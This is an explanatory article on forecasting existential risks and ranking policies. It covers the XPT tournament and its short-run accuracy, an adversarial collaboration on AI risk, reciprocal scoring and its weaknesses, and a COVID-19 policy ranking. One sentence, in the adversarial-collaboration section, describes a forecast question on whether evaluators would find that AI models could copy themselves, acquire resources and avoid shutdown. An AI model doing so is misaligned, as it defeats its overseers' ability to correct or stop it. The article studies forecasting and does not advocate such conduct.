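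Karger, who read the exchanges as they happened, thought some were excellent and others resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". In some, an expert would cite the estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion is not evidence, and the discussion would stall. On other questions, one person would point out a fact the other had forgotten, and the other would revise their forecast.

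The experts were also an unusual group. They had volunteered for a four-month project, and about 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. This selection could have made them more worried than experts in general, since the effective altruism movement has long taken extinction risks seriously, or less worried, since the most worried experts may have been too busy working on the dangers to take part. Three superforecasters declined because they thought the risks too small to be worth forecasting.

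Two evaluators assessed the XPT report in 2024 for The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, and asked for more statistical measures and more formal inference. The Unjournal later used the AI model Claude to compare versions of the paper. Claude's comparison indicated that the authors had not adopted this and several other major suggestions, though The Unjournal cautioned that Claude or the evaluators might be mistaken. The request seems reasonable given Karger's own example. The narrowing on AI extinction is statistically significant if the forecasts are independent, but these forecasters had spent months discussing them with one another.

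### How the short-run forecasts turned out

Participants made their final forecasts by October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, and superforecasters had done so more badly. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to what happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

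| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and the experts did worse than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts had expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate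 technology, but were more accurate only on AI.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical participant failed to beat two simple formulas, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. Such formulas do well on unlikely events that don't happen and on quantities that move slowly, and many of the questions were of these kinds. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change formula, but not that it beat the trend formula.

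Short-run accuracy did not indicate whose long-run estimates to trust, although the organisers had hoped it would. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the various long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Karger had expected a muddled result, because people who disagreed about extinction often gave similar forecasts for the next few years. The results therefore don't vindicate either the superforecasters' low estimates or the experts' high ones, even though the experts did better on AI benchmarks. More of the questions will resolve in 2030.

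### The adversarial collaboration on AI

The institute next tried a smaller and more intensive debate, led by Josh Rosenberg. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The organisers recruited 11 people who were sceptical of the risk from AI, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community recommended the concerned participants.

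Over about eight weeks, the two sides read background material, argued online, and held structured video calls with each other and with outside experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 30. Both sides forecast dozens of events that could happen by 2030 and said how each would change their estimate of the long-run risk.

At the start, the median concerned participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports final medians of 20% and 0.12%, so the two sides remained far apart.

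The organisers considered four explanations for the disagreement. The participants might have misunderstood each other. They might have expected different things to happen in the next few years, or agreed about those years but not about the following decades. Or they might have disagreed about the world more generally, including how well governments and societies cope with danger.

Karger, an organiser, rejects the first explanation because he judged that participants seemed to understand each other's arguments well by the end, though he concedes that readers may see it differently. The forecasts are firmer evidence against the second explanation. The best single question about events before 2030 would be expected to close about one point of the roughly 25-point gap.

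One of the questions that mattered most to the concerned group was whether an independent body such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would conclude that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics said such a finding would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. But they gave it only about a 1% chance, so they hardly expected it to change their minds.

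The evidence for the third explanation is stronger. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance of a broader set of terrible outcomes from AI, and the concerned group saw 40%. These outcomes included extinction and the loss of at least half the population with a large fall in wellbeing. Much of the dispute was therefore about when AI would become dangerous, though the two sides may also have had different ideas of what AI that outperforms people would be like.

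Some evidence for the fourth explanation comes from the XPT, where people who worried about one danger tended to worry about the others. But this could also be because AI makes biological or nuclear disasters more likely, which would give people who fear AI good reason to fear those too. Karger would like to ask both camps how close the world came to nuclear catastrophe during the Cold War, to see whether their answers correlate with their views on AI.

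The organisers chose these 22 people because they disagreed strongly, so their resistance is weak evidence of how an undecided official would respond to the same arguments. Karger also wonders whether probabilities are the wrong thing to argue about. People whose estimates of the risk differ tenfold might still agree on a policy, such as making AI developers liable for harm.

### Judging the arguments themselves

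Both studies tested whether arguments change people's minds, but the goal in the 2022 report was to reward arguments that make forecasts more accurate. If the true chance of extinction from AI was 6% in 2022, the AI experts who lowered their forecasts to 3% during the XPT became less accurate, even if the discussion that persuaded them was reasonable.

Reading explanations is also not enough to tell which ones improve forecasts. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that text is very hard to analyse quantitatively. The institute had research assistants summarise the main arguments in the XPT's millions of words. On AI, those who saw a high risk expected rapid progress, doubted that developers could align AI systems with human values and thought people would deploy dangerous systems anyway. Those who saw a low risk expected progress to slow and regulation to work. Karger warns that these summaries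 reflect the researchers' own understanding. They show which considerations mattered to people, but a well-argued explanation can still mislead readers.

Participants in the XPT gave both forecasts and reasons, but too few answered the short-run questions both early and late for the researchers to track how their forecasts changed. The resolved questions therefore can't be used to calculate persuasiveness directly. Karger would ask fewer questions next time. An organiser who wanted to use the formula would also have to record each reader's forecast immediately before and after each explanation, on enough questions that resolve within a year or two.

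## Scoring long-run forecasts and ranking policies without an outcome to check

Promising to pay forecasters later does not solve the problem of questions that have no timely answer. Lehmann (2024) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that experts have little reason to care about a reward that would arrive after a global catastrophe. Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait by comparing forecasts with one another.

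### How reciprocal scoring works

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes the method in detail. Members of two separate teams predict the other team's median forecast, and each forecaster's pay depends on the squared distance between her forecast and that median. If the other team's median for some catastrophe is 4%, a forecast of 5% is off by one percentage point and a forecast of 10% is off by six, so the penalty for 10% is 36 times as large.

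In the 2022 report, Karger and colleagues call pairing each slow question about the world with a reciprocal one "shadowing". Some of the paired questions resolve within a year or two, so the organiser can see whether reciprocal forecasts match what happened, and how quickly the match weakens as the events get further away. Karger and colleagues hope that quick feedback will slow the loss of accuracy, because they think people take more care when they will get their scores next week than when they must wait until 2040, but nobody has tested this over decades.

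### Removing the lazy answers

Paying forecasters to agree can lead them to choose an answer that takes little work. In the 2021 paper's example, three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They can say 0 without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after serious modelling. They cannot confer, and they win a prize only if all three give the same answer. Agreeing on any of these answers is an equilibrium, because no forecaster can do better by changing only their own answer. The organiser can't reward only the answer that careful work would produce, because she doesn't know what it is.

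To remove the lazy equilibria, the paper assumes that Bob and Charlie know at least one forecaster, here Anna, always works hard, and that everyone expects careful work to lead to the same answer. Bob can then win only by matching Anna. If he says 0 or 100 million, he will certainly get nothing, so he does the modelling, provided the prize is worth the effort. Charlie reasons the same way, and the paper concludes that 500 million is the only remaining equilibrium.

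This conclusion is slightly too strong even for three people. If Bob expects Charlie to say 0, Bob will win nothing whatever he does, so he has no reason to make an effort. The conclusion is much too strong for the version an organiser would run, which pays for closeness to a team's median. If Anna says 500 million and her eleven teammates say 0, the median is still 0, and the other team does best by saying 0 too. For the incentive to work, people have to believe that most of the other team, not just one member, will work hard.

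The paper's method therefore relies on superforecasters, who have reputations to protect. Scott Alexander discussed the paper in *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a November 2021 post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, and stressed that these forecasters must also know how good the others are. Otherwise, good forecasters will predict the poor answers they expect from bad ones.

Private information is another difficulty. A forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language has an incentive to ignore it if she thinks the other team has missed it. The authors propose using large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. With a dozen people, as in the authors' policy test, it is about 28%. Whoever finds the article must also persuade enough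 teammates to move the team's median.

Under the proposal, organizers would discourage laziness by requiring everyone to contribute visibly to discussions and by having outside judges rate the team's reasoning. To discourage cheating, they would hide who is on which team, monitor discussions and use more than two teams, so that having a friend on one of them is less useful.

### Errors that both teams share

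The paper also gives a formal model in which each forecaster chooses how much effort to spend. Her estimate scatters around the true value, and more effort reduces the scatter. She wants her forecast to be close to the truth for its own sake, and close to the average forecast for the prize. Her best forecast is a weighted average of what she believes and what she expects the others to say. Because everyone's estimate is centred on the truth, her own estimate is also her best guess of theirs, so she reports what she believes. A larger prize makes more effort worthwhile, which makes the combined forecast more precise.

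The forecasters in this model know nothing in advance. If they had all read one published estimate, exactly as reliable as each person's own research, the most accurate forecast would give the two equal weight. But the model's equations imply that a forecaster who cares equally about the truth and the prize should give her own research a weight of only one third, because the others have seen the published estimate and not her work. If she cares only about the prize, the weight falls to zero. This fits Waggoner and Chen's result, cited by Lehmann, that paying people for matching answers can at best reveal what everyone already knows.

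*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that makes private knowledge more useful. Participants forecast one after another, and the market may close at random after any forecast. It then pays most of them according to how closely their forecasts match the last one. The last forecaster has seen all the earlier forecasts, so one person's private evidence can influence the forecast used to score the others.

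Neither design protects against an error that everyone shares. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is 1%, but the evidence available to both teams points to 5%. Both medians will be about 5%. A forecaster who discovers the mistake and says 1% will be four percentage points from the medians, while those who repeat it lose almost nothing. A larger prize doesn't help, because extra effort in the model reduces only the scatter of the estimates, which brings the two teams closer together around the wrong number. In 2022, Karger and colleagues acknowledged that agreement between teams may reflect shared misconceptions.

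### The accuracy experiment

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested whether reciprocal scoring makes people less accurate than ordinary scoring. They recruited 1,479 people through the survey platform Prolific and kept 1,284 after excluding those who rushed, failed attention checks or gave illogical answers. Everyone forecast ten quantities for June 30, including COVID-19 cases in New York, the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and the number of earthquakes worldwide.

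The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes by trying to forecast closest to what happened, and another by trying to forecast closest to a panel of superforecasters. The control group could win the same prizes in a lottery. The 17 superforecasters on the panel competed to be closest to the real outcomes. The table gives each group's median error, in units based on the spread within the control group.

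| Group | People | Error of best guess | Error across the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Scored on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On best guesses, reciprocal scoring did about as well as scoring on outcomes (p = 0.40), and both beat the control group. Participants in the two scored groups also spent similar amounts of time and consulted similar numbers of sources.

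On the other measure, which covers forecasts from the 5th to the 95th percentile, the group scored on outcomes did better than the reciprocal group (p = 0.03). But this measure adds up the squared distance between each percentile and the outcome, so it favours narrow ranges whether or not the forecaster has grounds for confidence. It can't show which group better judged extreme outcomes, which matter most in work on existential risk.

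Lehmann calls the results very promising but notes that the experiment did not test the central idea of two teams predicting each other. Participants instead predicted a separate panel that was trying to forecast the real world, and the instructions told them that being as accurate as possible was the best way to win. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary people will work to match a panel they believe is accurate, but not that two teams paid only for matching each other will avoid the lazy equilibria.

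Lehmann's review covers more than 25 ways of rewarding honesty without an answer to check, and describes the evidence for them as limited and generally weak. It includes one encouraging test on unlikely events, by Atanasov and colleagues in 2025. Scoring people against a combination of others' forecasts made them more accurate than not scoring them, and about as accurate as scoring them with the Brier score.

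### Finding good forecasters sooner

Reciprocal scoring requires people with proven records, and ordinary tournaments can take years to produce such records. *Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters* (Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock, 2023; published in *Management Science* in 2025) addresses this delay.

Comparing forecasters with their peers is one source of early evidence. It also avoids the effect of luck in how events turn out, which makes ordinary measures of skill less reliable, according to *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds*. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* used peer comparisons to pick small groups, and sometimes single forecasters, whose later forecasts were about as accurate as those of much larger crowds.

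This is more direct evidence than the 2021 experiment provides. The 2022 report cites that experiment as showing that scores against peers and scores against outcomes are highly correlated, but the experiment compared the accuracy of different groups and reported no such correlation. Choosing people for their closeness to the crowd can also exclude someone who is right when the crowd is wrong, and a panel chosen this way would be especially prone to shared errors.

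### Asking what a policy would do

An organiser cannot reliably evaluate a mask mandate by asking how many people will die if the government imposes one and how many will die if it does not, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when a pandemic is severe.

For example, suppose that a pandemic is equally likely to be mild, with 100,000 deaths, or severe, with 400,000, and that a mandate would cut deaths by 10% either way. The government has a 20% chance of imposing the mandate if the pandemic is mild and an 80% chance if it is severe. A good forecaster would expect 306,000 deaths with a mandate and 160,000 without one. The mandate seems to cause 146,000 deaths, although it would prevent 25,000 on average.

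Karger and colleagues avoid this by asking forecasters to suppose that the policy takes effect immediately and everything else stays the same. A forecaster then learns nothing from the decision about how bad the pandemic is, and would expect 225,000 deaths. She also doesn't have to guess whether politicians would agree to the policy.

The mandate's estimated benefit still depends on the baseline. If the organiser asks how many people will die as things stand, the forecaster must allow for the chance that the government will impose the mandate anyway. Her answer in the example is 233,000, so the mandate appears to save only 8,000 lives. To recover the full 25,000, the organiser must ask how many people would die if the government did not impose it. The authors used the "as things stand" baseline in their test. In a footnote, they suggest adding the other question.

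### The COVID-19 ranking

That test took place over two weeks in the summer of 2020. Two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predicted US deaths from COVID-19, then predicted them again under each of 11 policies and two combinations of policies. They worked alone for four days before they could see their teammates' forecasts and comments. These were some of the estimated effects on deaths in 2020:

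| Policy | Lives saved |
|---|---|
| Mask mandate, free masks and three-week stay-at-home order | 48,000 |
| Three-week stay-at-home order alone | 27,500 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 10 people | 22,250 |
| Federal mask mandate alone | 20,750 |
| Closing schools | 15,000 |
| Ban on gatherings of more than 50 people | 7,500 |
| $20 billion prize for a vaccine | 0 |

The forecasters expected the three measures in the top row to save fewer lives together than the 64,750 their separate effects add up to. The vaccine prize comes last partly because the table stops at the end of 2020. The effect sizes are less certain than the ranking suggests. Subtracting one overall median from another, as the paper does elsewhere, gives the mask mandate 30,000 lives instead of 20,750.

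The two teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. They had not communicated, but they could read the same epidemiological models and news stories, and the prize rewarded agreement. Their forecasts of total deaths, which could be checked against actual counts, were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000, and the true figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, and the teams gave only a 5% chance of more than 300,000 deaths, but the count reached almost 317,000 by the end of September. The policy ranking could still be right, but agreeing with each other did not keep the teams from making the same large error about deaths.

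In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes departed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. One reason for doing so, chosen by seven people, was that their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's "even if it was objectively inaccurate".

Later research on actual policies supports parts of the ranking. A study of 114 European regions by Sharma and colleagues also found that banning only large gatherings did little, and that strict mask rules probably did more than closing schools. Several studies found weaker effects for stay-at-home orders than the forecasters expected. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander compared the ranking with a study by Brauner and colleagues and found the order roughly right. He suggested that the studies measured what a stay-at-home order adds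 to other restrictions, while the forecasters estimated its total effect. But even a perfect match would not have impressed him much, because the forecasters might have found the same study and copied its results.

### Absolute risk mitigation and a limited budget

For existential risks, Karger and colleagues would rank policies by absolute risk mitigation, the probability of the harm without the policy minus its probability with it. A policy that lowers the risk gets a positive score. The formula printed in the 2022 report appears to subtract in the opposite order, so the report's verbal definition is safer to use. Halving a risk of 1 in 1,000 scores a hundred times as much as halving a risk of 1 in 100,000.

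Teams estimate the chance of catastrophe with and without the policy on each branch of a conditional tree, then weight the branches by how likely they are. Suppose an early warning sign has a 50% chance of appearing. Without the policy, the chance of catastrophe is 20% if the sign appears and 4% if it does not, or 12% overall. If the policy lowers the 20% to 12% and changes nothing else, the overall chance falls to 8%, and the absolute risk mitigation is four percentage points. Estimating by branch also shows where two teams disagree, so they can exchange explanations and forecast again.

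The best policy depends on how much money is available. The report imagines three:

| Cost | Risk reduction | Reduction per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 point | 1 point |
| $100 million | 2 points | 0.02 points |
| $1 billion | 5 points | 0.005 points |

The $1 million policy removes by far the most risk per dollar. But a policymaker who can spend up to $100 million on one policy should choose the $100 million policy, because it removes twice as much risk as the $1 million one. The $1 billion policy would remove the most risk but exceeds her budget. Choosing the $100 million policy assumes that she has no better use for the other $99 million. If several cheap policies were available, she might do better to fund a combination of them.

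### Facts, values and decisions

Policy forecasts are the hardest part of the design to check, because even waiting will not reveal what would have happened if the government had chosen differently. An organiser could reduce the problem by including some policies that a government is about to test in a randomised trial. As Lehmann notes, a proper scoring rule still rewards honesty when there is only a chance that someone will check the answer. If forecasters did not know which policies were in trials, they would have a reason to be honest about all of them. This would work for some public health measures, but a treaty to prevent nuclear war could hardly be tested in a randomised trial.

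Teams may also recommend different policies because they want different things. Karger and colleagues propose checking this by describing the same choice in two ways. In one, society already spends $10 billion a year on watching for asteroids. In the other, the programme is only a proposal. The expected number of lives saved is the same, so a team that would keep the programme but would not start it is favouring the status quo. Similar checks can reveal disagreements about how much future lives count or who should bear the costs. Karger and colleagues accept that some mixture of facts and values will always remain, but asking for probabilities before recommendations would make the mixture easier to see.

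There is little evidence that such forecasts have changed decisions. The COVID-19 teams made their forecasts while the US government could still have acted on them, but the paper is dated October 2021 and does not report that any official used the ranking. The 2022 report proposed randomised trials to measure whether policymakers change their views more when they see forecasts from better conditional trees, but these trials would not measure whether their decisions change. In May 2025, Lehmann's review advised against using this kind of scoring in policy until researchers have better evidence that it works.

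Trust may be an obstacle too. Alexander was excited by reciprocal scoring but thought it lacked a prediction market's obvious protection against bias. He wrote that if the same forecasters had estimated the effects of restrictions before the pandemic, people would have doubted them just as they doubted ordinary experts.

Officials who do trust the numbers may still ignore small probabilities. Karger and colleagues would try to educate policymakers who pay attention to a threat to a billion lives only if its probability is above 1%. If that failed, these policymakers would not consider a policy that cut such a threat from 0.5% to 0.1%, although it would save four million lives in expectation.
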